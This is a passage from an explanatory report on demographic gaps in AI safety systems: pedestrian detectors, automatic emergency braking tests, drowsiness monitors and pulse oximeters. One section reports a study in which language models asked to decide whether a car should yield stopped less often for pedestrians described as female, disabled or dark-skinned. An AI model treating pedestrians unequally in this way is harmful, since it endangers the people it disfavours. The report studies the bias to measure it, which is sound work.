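A system can also learn a shortcut, a feature that usually goes along with the right answer but has no connection to it. Sagawa and colleagues built an example, called Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds appeared over water and most of the landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way relied partly on the background. It classified 97.3 percent of new images correctly on average, but only 60 percent in its worst group.

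A pedestrian detector could develop a similar weakness if nearly everyone in its training images were upright on a sidewalk. It would then do worse on a child crouching in the road, and adding more photographs of children on sidewalks would not help much.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model to minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

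Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Each group has a weight when training starts. At each step, the program measures the loss on a few examples, increases the weights of groups with high losses and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model, giving more influence to groups with larger weights. Suppose two groups start at 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. If the program multiplies each weight by $e^{0.5 \times \text{loss}}$ and rescales, the weights become 0.40 and 0.60. The second group's weight keeps growing until its loss is no longer the higher one.

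At first, group DRO did not help on every task. Large networks can memorize their training images, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves nothing to rebalance. When networks were trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy on new images was 41.1 percent under both ordinary training and group DRO. The researchers then prevented memorization by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early. With a strong penalty, the worst group's accuracy rose to 86.7 percent under group DRO but fell to 37.8 percent under ordinary training.

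The researchers also compared group DRO with upweighting, which gives groups more influence the smaller they are. The third task, MultiNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy on new examples after they tuned each method.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
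| | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Upweighting small groups is simpler than group DRO and achieved most of the improvement on the two image tasks. It failed on MultiNLI because small groups are not necessarily difficult, so training gave too much weight to the rarest group and too little to the others. Group DRO instead adjusts each group's weight according to its actual loss.

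These gains are large compared with the drop of 1.4 to 3.5 points in average accuracy, but all three tasks involve classifying an image or a pair of sentences, not finding people in a street. The method also needs a group label for every training example, which most collections of street images lack. And if a group's loss is high because its members are hard to make out, group DRO will keep shifting weight to that group even though its loss can't fall much, which may reduce accuracy for everyone else.

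### A weaker signal

A detector has less visual information about people who are small, dim or partly hidden in an image. If one group appears that way more often, its miss rate will be higher even when the detector detects equally visible people at the same rate.

Obstruction can also hide a gap. In an appendix, Wilson and colleagues tested their eight COCO-trained models on the BDD100K training images, which were new to those models and contained 789 darker-skinned people instead of 100. The AP75 gap disappeared, with averages of 62.0 percent for lighter-skinned people and 62.2 percent for darker-skinned people. When the researchers excluded partly hidden people, a 3.5-point gap returned (68.6 percent for lighter-skinned people against 65.1 percent for darker-skinned people). Their counts imply that 32 percent of lighter-skinned people were partly hidden, compared with 28 percent of darker-skinned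 people, so obstruction lowered the lighter-skinned group's score more.

The 3.5-point gap is also much smaller than the 12.5-point gap the same models showed on unobstructed people in the smaller sample. Chance probably inflated the earlier figure. The reweighting experiment used that smaller sample, so this is another reason not to read much into its results.

To find out whether visibility explains a gap, an evaluator has to compare people who are equally visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) helps with this by sorting detection errors into categories, using labels that mark exactly which pixels belong to each person or object. These labels are more precise than a box drawn around a person, which may also contain part of a parked car.

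Li and colleagues suggest brightening images and raising their contrast before the detector processes them. Their results give little reason to think higher contrast would help children much. The gap between children and adults was 18.3 points in the lowest-contrast images, 21.1 in the middle group and 18.1 in the highest-contrast images. Brightening looks more promising, since the gap was smaller by day, but a photograph brightened by software does not contain the detail of one taken in daylight.

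### Would balanced data protect children?

Brandão noted two reasons why children are scarce in training images. Children up to 14 made up only about 18 percent of France's population, and they are often in school when researchers take photographs. If this scarcity were the only cause of children's higher miss rate, training on as many children as adults would eliminate the difference. But he also listed children's small size and varied postures as possible explanations, and a balanced training set would not address those.

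*Age Should Not Matter* (2022) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers relabeled INRIA, the photo collection Brandão used, and trained a detector called SSD on it. In one experiment, they added mirror images of the children already in the training data. This lowered the miss rate only for adults in two of the three training setups, and for both groups in the third. The gap between the groups widened because the added images mainly helped adults.

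The researchers' conclusion that the number of examples is not a cause of the gap is too strong. A mirrored photograph shows the same child in the same posture, so the experiment gave children more weight but added hardly any variety. It therefore provides little evidence about how adding photographs of new children would affect the gap.

In another, more informative experiment, the researchers trained SSD on equal numbers of adult and child boxes and varied the size to which it shrinks each image before detecting people. With images of 150 by 150 pixels, the miss rate for children was very high even though the training data were balanced. Larger images, of up to 600 by 600 pixels, greatly reduced the misses. The researchers concluded that children's smaller boxes are one of the main reasons for the gap.

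The geometry of a camera explains why. A person's height in the image, in pixels, is

$$h = \frac{f \times H \times h_{\text{image}}}{D \times H_{\text{sensor}}}$$

where $f$ is the focal length of the lens, $H$ is the person's real height, $D$ is their distance, and $h_{\text{image}}$ and $H_{\text{sensor}}$ are the height of the image in pixels and of the sensor in millimeters. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, applied this formula to a thermal camera and a pedestrian 50 meters away, which they take as the distance at which a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour must detect someone. An adult 1.75 meters tall is 28.8 pixels high in the image, and a child 1 meter tall is 16.5. An adult would have to stand 87.5 meters away to look that small.

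Changing the camera alters these numbers, but changing the mix of training images does not. On the second sensor that Arbez and colleagues tested, the child is 23.3 pixels tall, 41 percent taller than on the first. But that camera's field of view is 30 degrees instead of 42, so it covers less of the street on either side, where a child might run out.

Better training can still help a detector get more from the pixels it has. In *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users*, Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2021) used self-training, in which an existing detector labels new images and a new detector learns from those labels. This produced 9.7 million boxes around people of all ages. Miss rates fell by up to 9.2 percent for adults, 8.5 percent for children and 6.5 percent for the elderly, so older people gained least. In *Age Should Not Matter*, the same approach helped children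 by up to 3.9 points, compared with 0.4 for adults. The researchers' reported spread implies that the gap narrowed from between 6.2 and 9.2 points to between 4.2 and 5.8.

Balanced data are therefore not enough for children, although more data may well help. We still don't know how much of the gap between children and adults comes from size alone. Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image. If most of the gap disappeared in that comparison, engineers should work on resolution. If most of it remained, the likelier causes would be children's postures and their scarcity in training images. Li and colleagues have released their labels, so anyone could run this test.

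### One threshold for everyone

A gap can come partly from the confidence threshold and partly from people for whom the detector produces no adequate box at all. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results show the size of each part for the larger general version of YOLOv12. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between standing and walking people was 15.7 points. With every box kept, it was still 4.6 points, so the threshold accounts for about 11 points, and changing it cannot remove the other 4.6.

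Using a different threshold for each group can equalize their miss rates. An engineer chooses an acceptable miss rate, then uses each group's scores on a set of labeled images to find the threshold that produces it. If 10 percent of adults score below 0.5 and 10 percent of children score below 0.3, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 give both groups a miss rate of 10 percent.

Applying a lower detection threshold to children is hard in a car, because the system has to detect a pedestrian before it can classify that pedestrian as a child. It would have to rely on something it can measure beforehand, for example by lowering the threshold for bounding boxes that are short for their distance. That would also cause more false alarms from objects such as fire hydrants and trash cans. None of the pedestrian audits tested this approach, so how much unnecessary braking it would cause is unknown.

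The problem also occurs in face recognition, where the threshold determines how similar two photographs must be to count as the same person. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) applied one threshold to four groups and measured how often each system matched two different people. At every reported resolution, the rate was highest for African faces and well below average for Caucasian ones. Training on low-resolution images made the systems more accurate but did not consistently reduce this difference.

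### Inconsistent labels

Labeling errors can train a detector to miss people. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), experts checked 200 images for pedestrians without a bounding box. In one image, the original annotators had probably overlooked a person almost completely hidden by a car. If a detector finds this person during training, the detection counts as an error, which pushes the detector to give lower scores to people who look similar. If annotators overlook small or hidden people most often, this effect will be stronger for children.

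Annotators can also apply different rules to different images. In an early round of labeling for Arbez and colleagues' data, experts marked objects as small as 4 pixels tall in only some of the images. The team warns that this inconsistency can make test results unreliable, and its labeling rules set a minimum height of 10 pixels.

Other fixes can cause new errors when labels are wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that if one group's labels contain far more errors than other groups' labels, group DRO may make the model fit those errors. The wrong labels keep the group's loss high, so group DRO keeps raising the group's weight and the model learns the errors more thoroughly. It therefore makes sense to check a sample of each group's labels before giving any group more weight.

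### Collecting the missing examples

Targeted collection means finding out which people a system handles badly and then gathering more images of them. It is the most direct way to fix a shortage of examples, and it also provides labeled images for testing. But suitable public data are rare. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), which presents a system that adapts traffic signals to people who need more time to cross, reports that widely used collections lack images with labels for children, elderly people and wheelchair users. It identifies only one public collection, BGVP, that has all three. Brandão pointed out that privacy concerns and legal limits on photographing children make such collections harder to build.

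In experiments with face detectors, *WIDER-FAIR* found that leaving Black people out of the training images increased the disparity between ethnic groups more than leaving out any other group. A team with a limited budget could run a similar test to decide whose pictures to collect first.

Training on new data can also narrow one gap while widening another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained the smaller version of YOLOv12 on CityPersons, a collection of images of pedestrians in European cities. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between standing and walking people fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between people seen from the side and from behind rose from 7.7 to 11.5. The researchers were not trying to help a particular group, but a team with that aim would face the same risk, so it should measure every group again after each round of training.

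### Generating them instead

Synthetic images can provide examples of people who are rare in photographs or dangerous to photograph. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) used a game engine to create unusual pedestrians, such as children playing in the street. Many of the generated scenes looked unrealistic, so the researchers trained a second program to select the most realistic ones and then trained detectors on those.

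*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), the clearest recent comparison with real data, tested several ways of training a disease classifier on image slices from medical scans. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Training data | Average score | Worst subgroup's score |
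|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| A balanced subset of the real slices | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 balanced synthetic slices | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| All real and 40,000 balanced synthetic slices | 0.852 | 0.33 |

Balancing the data by discarding real slices helped the worst subgroup a little but lowered the average. Adding synthetic slices improved both, though the worst subgroup still did far worse than the average. But synthetic images are least reliable when real ones are scarce. When the researchers had only 500 real slices, adding the same 40,000 synthetic ones made the classifier worse, because the differences between generated and real images outweighed what it could learn from so few real ones.

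*SynthFaces* (2026) illustrates a different trade-off, between equal error rates and overall accuracy. It compares face recognition models by the ratio between the error rates of different racial groups, where 1 means equality. A model trained on its balanced synthetic faces had an average ratio of 1.097 across five benchmarks, compared with 1.531 for a model trained on Vec2Face, another synthetic collection. But the fairer model was less accurate overall, so its better ratio does not show that anyone is better protected.

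*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) argues that the mix of synthetic examples that most reduces a gap between groups need not include the same number for each group, especially if the system also has to stay accurate. A group that is harder to recognize may need more examples than the others.

### Gains that disappear at a new site

A fix that works on one collection of images may fail on another. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes classifiers trained first on synthetic chest X-rays and then on real ones. The researchers measured the gap between patient subgroups on four collections of real X-rays.

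| Collection | Gap without synthetic images | Gap with synthetic images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.114 | 0.085 | −25.4% |
| NIH | 0.210 | 0.168 | −20.0% |
| MIMIC | 0.110 | 0.104 | −5.5% |
| PadChest | 0.295 | 0.315 | +6.8% |

The gap grew on PadChest, where it was already largest. The confidence intervals before and after overlap on all four collections, though only barely on CheXpert, so most of these changes could be due to chance. But on every collection, synthetic images reduced the difference between groups in how often the classifiers failed to diagnose disease.

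Similar doubts apply to video. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews earlier work on programs that detect faked videos of people, in which balancing the training data by gender brought only limited improvement when used alone. The fairness gained from synthetic faces sometimes did not carry over to real footage. One reason is that a program can learn to recognize traces left by the image generator, which real footage does not contain.

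*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) examined most directly whether fairness improvements carry over to new settings. Medical imaging models can detect a patient's demographic traits from a scan and use them as a shortcut to a diagnosis. When the researchers removed these shortcuts, the gaps between groups narrowed and the models stayed accurate, as long as the test data came from the same source as the training data. The improvement in fairness did not hold on data from other sources. A change of setting can lower accuracy more for some groups than for others, creating a new gap that the original correction did not address.

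The researchers conclude that a model may not be fair in a new hospital, even if its developer gives an assurance that it was fair when tested. They suggest that monitoring a model where it is used may be worth more than any guarantee it comes with.

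## Do the gaps found in image tests appear in cars on the road?

There is little direct evidence on whether production cars brake less reliably for children than for adults. Track tests show that automatic emergency braking (AEB) in several recent models fails for dummies in reflective clothing, including a child-sized one, and crash data show that pedestrian AEB does almost nothing on dark roads. But these results don't confirm that the gaps found in image audits also appear on the road. The audits scored detectors on one photograph at a time, whereas a car takes many pictures of the same person, usually from closer each time.

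### Many frames instead of one

A car's software links its detections across frames into a track, a running estimate of where a person is and which way they are moving. If the detector misses the person in one frame, the software can continue the track by assuming that they kept moving as before. Tracking also helps prevent false alarms, because the software can wait to brake until it has detected something in several frames.

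That wait can bring back a gap between groups. Suppose the software needs three detections in a row, the camera delivers ten frames a second, and each frame is a separate chance to detect the person, with probability $q$. The average number of frames needed is

$$\frac{1 - q^3}{(1 - q)\,q^3}$$

At the average miss rates Li and colleagues report, 23.75 percent for adults and 43.89 percent for children, starting a track takes an average of 5.3 frames for an adult and 10.6 for a child. Nearly everyone is eventually tracked, but at 10 frames a second the child's track starts about half a second later. At 30 frames a second, the delay would be less than a fifth of a second.

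A detector that misses a child in one video frame will probably miss her in the next, because a child who is small, dimly lit or half turned away looks much the same a tenth of a second later. Tracking would then help very little until the car was close enough for her to fill more of the image. In that case, the car would first detect some people at a shorter distance than others, a gap that an auditor can measure on video but not on unrelated photographs.

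### What half a second costs

ADAC, the German automobile club, put the distance a car needs for an emergency stop from 50 km/h at about 28 meters, according to *ADAC empfiehlt reflektierende Kleidung für Schulkinder* (2016). That fits a driver who takes one second to react, during which the car covers 13.9 meters, and who then brakes at about 7 meters per second squared. An automatic system can react faster than a driver, but it still needs the braking distance:

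$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 13.8 \text{ meters}$$

A car that starts to brake 13.8 meters from a child stops just short of her. If it starts half a second later, it has traveled another 6.9 meters at full speed, and it hits her at

$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{2avt} = \sqrt{2 \times 7 \times 13.9 \times 0.5} \approx 9.9 \text{ meters per second,}$$

or about 35 km/h.

The delay makes this much difference only when the car barely has time to stop. If the child is in plain view 60 meters ahead, a car that detects her half a second late can still stop easily. If she runs out from behind a parked car 15 meters ahead, the system has less than a tenth of a second to react.

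Early detection is harder at higher speeds because the car must recognize a pedestrian from farther away. Braking distance quadruples when speed doubles, so the same car needs 55 meters to brake from 100 km/h. That is slightly more than the 50 meters Arbez and colleagues assumed when they calculated how small a child appears to a camera.

### Adding radar and lidar

Many cars use other sensors along with cameras. A camera records shape and color but needs light, and a single camera can only estimate distance indirectly. Radar bounces radio waves off objects to measure their distance and speed. It works in the dark but gives only a rough outline, and a person reflects far less of the signal than a car does. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure distance and build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. It also works at night, and most robotaxis have it.

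Combining these signals is called sensor fusion, and how much it narrows a gap depends on the rule for combining them. In the following invented example, the camera misses adults and children at rates close to those in Li and colleagues' audit, and a radar independently misses 10 percent of each group.

| Rule for braking | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 24% | 44% | 20 |
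| Either sensor detects the person | 2.4% | 4.4% | 2 |
| Both sensors detect the person | 31.6% | 49.6% | 18 |

If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, the gap almost disappears, although the car still misses children 1.8 times as often as adults. But it also brakes for either sensor's false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces unnecessary braking but leaves most of the gap. Assuming that radar detects children and adults equally well may also be too optimistic, since a child's smaller body probably reflects less of the signal.

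Manufacturers use different sensors to detect pedestrians. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes tests of eight small SUVs from the 2019 to 2022 model years. Some used one camera, some used two, some combined a camera with radar, and the Volkswagen Taos used only radar. A gap measured on camera images could therefore affect one of these cars strongly and another not at all.

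### Are research detectors a fair stand-in?

When they released their audit in 2023, Li and colleagues argued that manufacturers keep their detection software secret but usually build on the same open-source models, so their products probably have the same biases. This is plausible for children, because they take up fewer pixels than adults in any camera's image, regardless of the software.

A research detector is only one part of a production car's safety system. A manufacturer can train it on much more driving footage, tune it to one camera, and add tracking and radar. Li and colleagues' detectors also missed almost a quarter of adults, and a system that did so at close range would do badly in any braking test. Their 20-point gap is therefore a poor estimate for production cars, even if those cars have a gap in the same direction. For skin tone, the tests on photographs found no consistent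 gap to extrapolate from.

Testing the finished car avoids this dispute, because it doesn't matter which model the manufacturer started from. Testers drive toward a dummy on a closed track and record whether the car stops.

### Braking for dummies at night

In 2022, IIHS began rating pedestrian AEB at night. The test dummies either crossed the road or stood in the car's lane near the edge of the road, facing away from the car. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reported the results.

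IIHS tested the cars at speeds from 12 to 37 mph. With high beams on, most cars in the second-best category avoided the dummy at 12 and 25 mph, but most struggled with low beams, and none avoided it at 37 mph when it stood in the lane with its back to the car. The cars that earned no credit barely slowed or didn't slow at all in several scenarios.

Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians at night. In 2025 AAA, the American automobile club, tested four cars with an adult dummy crossing in front of them at 25 mph. At night they avoided 60 percent of collisions, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. High-visibility clothing sometimes improved avoidance and sometimes caused a complete loss of detection. In its report, quoted by Streetsblog USA (2025), AAA advises against relying solely on automation to detect pedestrians.

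IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) examined clothing in more detail. The researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the track. They dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, much like those on road workers' clothes. They also varied the light on the crosswalk, up to the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends. The table shows the average percentage of its speed that each car, with its low beams on, lost before reaching the dummy, where 100 percent means it stopped in time.

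| Car | Added light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
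| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the CX-5 in 88 percent, while the Forester hit it once. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips. More light helped both cars when the dummy wore black, but the CX-5 slowed slightly less for the dummy in white as the light increased.

The CR-V had already earned the second-highest grade in IIHS's nighttime rating. The adult and child dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue pants, so the rating couldn't reveal a problem with reflective clothing. The Forester's results show that technology already on sale can avoid the problem, although three cars are too few to tell how common it is.

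### Children in reflective clothing

ADAC ran a similar test, which included a child dummy, on six newer cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. The club announced the results in *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (October 2026).

In *ADAC-Studie*, Hesse (2026) reports that all six cars tested braked in time for an adult in an ordinary safety vest and detected a child dummy in dark clothing. Nearly all of them failed when the child dummy wore reflective clothing and a school satchel, and only the Mercedes detected it when it ran out from behind a parked car. Most of the cars also reacted too late, or not at all, to an adult in standard reflective work clothing.

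ADAC based the runs on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, but set a separate reference speed for each car, so the results can't be used to rank the six cars or estimate a general failure rate. They are more useful for comparing how one car responds to different clothing. If a car detects a child dummy in dark clothes but misses one in reflective clothes, the problem is the reflective clothing rather than a general failure to detect children.

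Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* adds that reflectors placed low on the body caused the problem. This fits the IIHS results, in which two cars performed worse with strips on the limbs than with a jacket. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users, not the sensors, and thinks updates could fix many of the failures. The software may fail because bright strips on a dark body look unlike most of the people in its training images, but neither test can confirm this.

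Some groups wear reflective material far more than others, although clothing isn't a demographic trait. Road workers, police officers and paramedics wear it for work, and parents put it on schoolchildren because human drivers notice it. A driver at night can see someone in dark clothes from 25 meters and someone in reflective clothes from 140, according to figures from ADAC's foundation in Familienportal.NRW's *Good visibility through the dark season*. ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothes, which is sensible because most drivers watch the road themselves.

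Another example involving a child comes from ADAC's tests of automatic braking in reverse. *Der ADAC sieht Nachholbedarf bei rückwärtigen Notbremsassistenen* reports that one of the ten cars tested, a Mercedes E 220, failed to detect a child dummy sitting on a toy car behind it. A low, seated child is an unusual shape, but a driver backing out of a driveway might well encounter one.

An overall grade can hide such a failure. In *Notbremssysteme für Rückwärtsfahrt*, the Austrian automobile club ÖAMTC counts the child on a toy car as a stationary obstacle, along with a parked vehicle. Stationary obstacles make up 20 percent of the grade. If the two count equally, a car that failed only the test with the child would score 90 percent, which the club grades as "good."

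### What crash records can show

According to IIHS, pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has almost no effect on dark roads, where a large share of fatal pedestrian crashes happen. People who often walk after dark benefit less, whatever their age or skin tone. The 27 percent figure is an average over all pedestrians, so it doesn't show whether children benefit as much as adults.

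Death counts can't show this either. Of the 7,080 pedestrians killed in the United States in 2024, 172 were aged 14 or younger, according to NHTSA's *Children* (2026). That is about 3 deaths per million children, compared with roughly 25 per million people 15 and older. The difference probably has more to do with when, where and how far people walk than with how well cars detect them, so children's death rate could be lower even if AEB were much worse at protecting them.

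To measure a gap directly, a researcher would need to know whether the car had automatic emergency braking, whether it was switched on, whether it detected the person, and who that person was. Police reports usually include a victim's age and sex but rarely record skin tone or what the car's software detected. Successful braking often leaves no record because there is no crash to report.

Comparing cars with and without AEB could partly avoid this problem. Suppose the version of a model without AEB hits 1,000 adults and 50 children, while the version with AEB, driven the same distance on the same kinds of streets, hits 700 adults and 45 children. AEB would have prevented 30 percent of the adult crashes but 10 percent of the child crashes. Researchers wouldn't need to know how many children were on those streets, as long as both versions encountered the same mix of people. But a drop from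 50 to 45 could easily be chance, and the comparison would fail if families with children tended to buy one version and live near other families.

Robotaxi companies keep better records, because their cars store sensor data from encounters that end safely as well as from crashes. Waymo, for example, has published separate injury crash rates for pedestrians and cyclists, but each rate combines children and adults. An operator could label the people in a sample of its recordings by age and report how far away its cars first detected each age group. This would show more directly than crash counts whether the gaps found in image tests appear on the road.

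### Deciding whether to yield

A car can also detect a pedestrian but fail to stop because of how its software makes decisions. Some researchers now want to use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, to make these decisions. Vision-language models can also take images as input. Human drivers already treat pedestrians unequally at crossings. In one American study, Black pedestrians waited 32 percent longer than white pedestrians.

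Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested whether language models that make driving decisions have biases similar to those of human drivers. The team included Brandão, who ran the 2019 audit. To build their benchmark, FairYield, they turned street images into 3,157 short written scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, and removed any mention of the pedestrian's traits. They then made copies of each scene that differed only in one added trait, such as gender, age or disability, and asked each model whether the car should stop.

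Three of the four language models stopped almost every time in most conditions. The fourth, Qwen-3, a small model with about 8 billion parameters, had a median stop rate of about 70 percent. It stopped in 92 percent of scenes when the text gave no gender and in 61 percent when the pedestrian was female. When the text described the pedestrian as "paralysed," it stopped in only 10 percent.

All four models stopped less often for "paralysed" pedestrians, but by widely varying amounts. Llama-3.1 still stopped in 95 percent of those scenes, compared with at least 99.6 percent for every other disability label. GPT-4o, the only large model in the test, showed few significant differences, and some of those were only about half a percentage point.

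The 10 percent result is alarming, but the wording may explain part of it. A paralyzed person starting to walk across the road is a contradiction, and a small model may respond as if the person isn't crossing. The contradiction can't explain everything, because Qwen-3 also had some of its lowest stop rates for pedestrians described as "nonspeaking" or as having ADHD, neither of which affects walking.

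A car wouldn't normally receive a sentence about a pedestrian's disability or religion. But the model that wrote the scene descriptions for a set of 3,346 images mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being prompted to. If a car turns images into text before deciding, traits could enter its decisions in the same way. Developers could filter them out, and on average the models stopped more often when they weren't given the pedestrian's traits.

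The researchers had no pairs of photographs that differed only in who was crossing, so they tested vision-language models differently. They used images that the model had labeled as showing a pedestrian who wanted to cross and a car that needed to stop. They then prompted it separately for whether the car should stop and for the pedestrian's traits. Qwen-2.5-VL output a decision to stop for 7 percent of the people it classified as "fair white" and for none of those it classified as having dark skin.

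This is weaker evidence of bias than the text test, since the scenes differed and the traits were the model's own estimates. A more basic problem is that the four models' median stop rates ranged from 1 to 30 percent, even in scenes they had just classified as requiring a stop, so none of them could safely make this decision for anyone.

Yoldas and colleagues argue that biases in static tests signal a significant risk in real vehicles. That is a good reason to test any such model before it controls a car, but none of the tests involved a moving vehicle, so the results don't show how today's cars behave. All but one of the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because a car would have to run its model on board.

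### Protection for people inside the car

Cars also monitor the people inside them. Some can warn a driver who leaves a child behind, a mistake that can be fatal in hot weather. A Swiss test of these systems, TCS's *Achtung, Kind im Auto* (2026), found weaknesses with newborns, although infants are among those most at risk from heat.

Other systems use a camera to watch the driver's face for signs of drowsiness, such as closed eyes and yawning. Lamprou and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models for this task work equally well for everyone. ALFIE, the EU-funded project behind the study, describes it in *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* Five of the models were publicly available and one was the team's own. The researchers ran each model on full camera frames and again on images cropped to the face, which gave 12 configurations. The test set had about 2,000 images, half showing drowsy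 drivers. Five annotators labeled each driver's apparent ethnicity and gender, and whether they wore glasses or had facial hair.

One model missed 31 percent of drowsy women and 15 percent of drowsy men, a gap that its overall accuracy did not show. Results were significantly better, in the statistical sense, for men than for women in 7 of the 12 configurations. They were worse for drivers with glasses than for other drivers in 9, which makes sense because glasses partly cover the eyes.

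The gaps were largest between ethnic groups. The best-served and worst-served groups differed by 27 to 42 points in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the worst served. A shortage of Middle Eastern drivers in the training images could be the cause of that group's low scores. The researchers argue that a shortage of examples can't fully explain them because the Middle Eastern group was one of the largest in their test, but a large test group only makes the measurement more reliable.

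There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of these gaps. Comparing the best and worst of six groups gives a larger difference than comparing two groups chosen in advance. The images came from three collections, and if one ethnic group appeared mostly in one of them, differences in cameras or lighting could look like differences between people.

The models performed significantly better on drivers with beards in 9 of the 12 configurations, although a beard doesn't make tiredness easier to see. They had probably learned a shortcut, much as the bird classifier in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment relied on the background. If the bearded drivers in the training images were drowsy more often, for example, a model could have treated a beard as a sign of drowsiness.

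The two models ranked highest by average fairness score were close to guessing at random. A coin flip would miss half of drowsy women and half of drowsy men, so its gap would be zero, but it would protect both groups worse than the model that missed 31 percent of women and 15 percent of men.

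## How does a pulse oximeter misread darker skin, and what harm follows?

When blood oxygen is low, many pulse oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin at the same true saturation. The average difference is only a percentage point or two, but it can double or triple the share of low-oxygen cases that the device misses. Researchers have linked these errors to delayed treatment for COVID-19, but the evidence that they cause deaths is much weaker.

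### From two colors of light to one number

Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs much more red light when it has given up its oxygen. It also absorbs less infrared light, though that difference is smaller. The ratio of red absorption, at about 660 nanometers, to infrared absorption, at about 900 to 940 nanometers, therefore depends on the blood's oxygen saturation.

Skin, bone and the blood in the veins also absorb light, but the amount hardly changes from one moment to the next. Arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the light that reaches the sensor dips slightly with each pulse. The oximeter divides the size of this dip by the average light level, once for red and once for infrared, and then divides the red result by the infrared one. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, write this ratio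 as

$$R = \frac{\Delta T_{\text{red}} / \bar{T}_{\text{red}}}{\Delta T_{\text{IR}} / \bar{T}_{\text{IR}}}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in transmitted light over a pulse and $\bar{T}$ is the average. The calibration curve then turns the ratio into a percentage:

$$\text{SpO2} = C_1 - C_2 R$$

The manufacturer chooses $C_1$ and $C_2$ so that the readings match the volunteers' blood samples. Suppose they are 110 and 25. If each pulse dims the red light by 1.6 percent and the infrared by 2 percent, $R$ is 0.8 and the oximeter shows 90 percent. If the blood carries more oxygen and each pulse dims the red light by only 1.2 percent, $R$ is 0.6 and the oximeter shows 95 percent.

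Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, should make no difference to this calculation. If it absorbs half of the red light, it halves both the dip and the average, and the ratio stays the same.

### What melanin does to the red light

That reasoning assumes light of a single wavelength, but ordinary oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), whose red light covers a band tens of nanometers wide. In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) explain that melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more than the longer ones, so the light that gets through is, on average, a slightly deeper red. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs this deeper red less, so the red dip shrinks, $R$ falls, and the oximeter shows a higher number. In the example above, a red dip of 1.44 percent instead of 1.6 would lower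 $R$ to 0.72 and raise the reading from 90 to 92.

The error grows as oxygen falls because the shift mainly changes how strongly hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs light, and fully oxygenated blood contains almost no hemoglobin in that state. Melanin may also shift the infrared light, but this has little effect because hemoglobin's absorption is nearly flat across that band.

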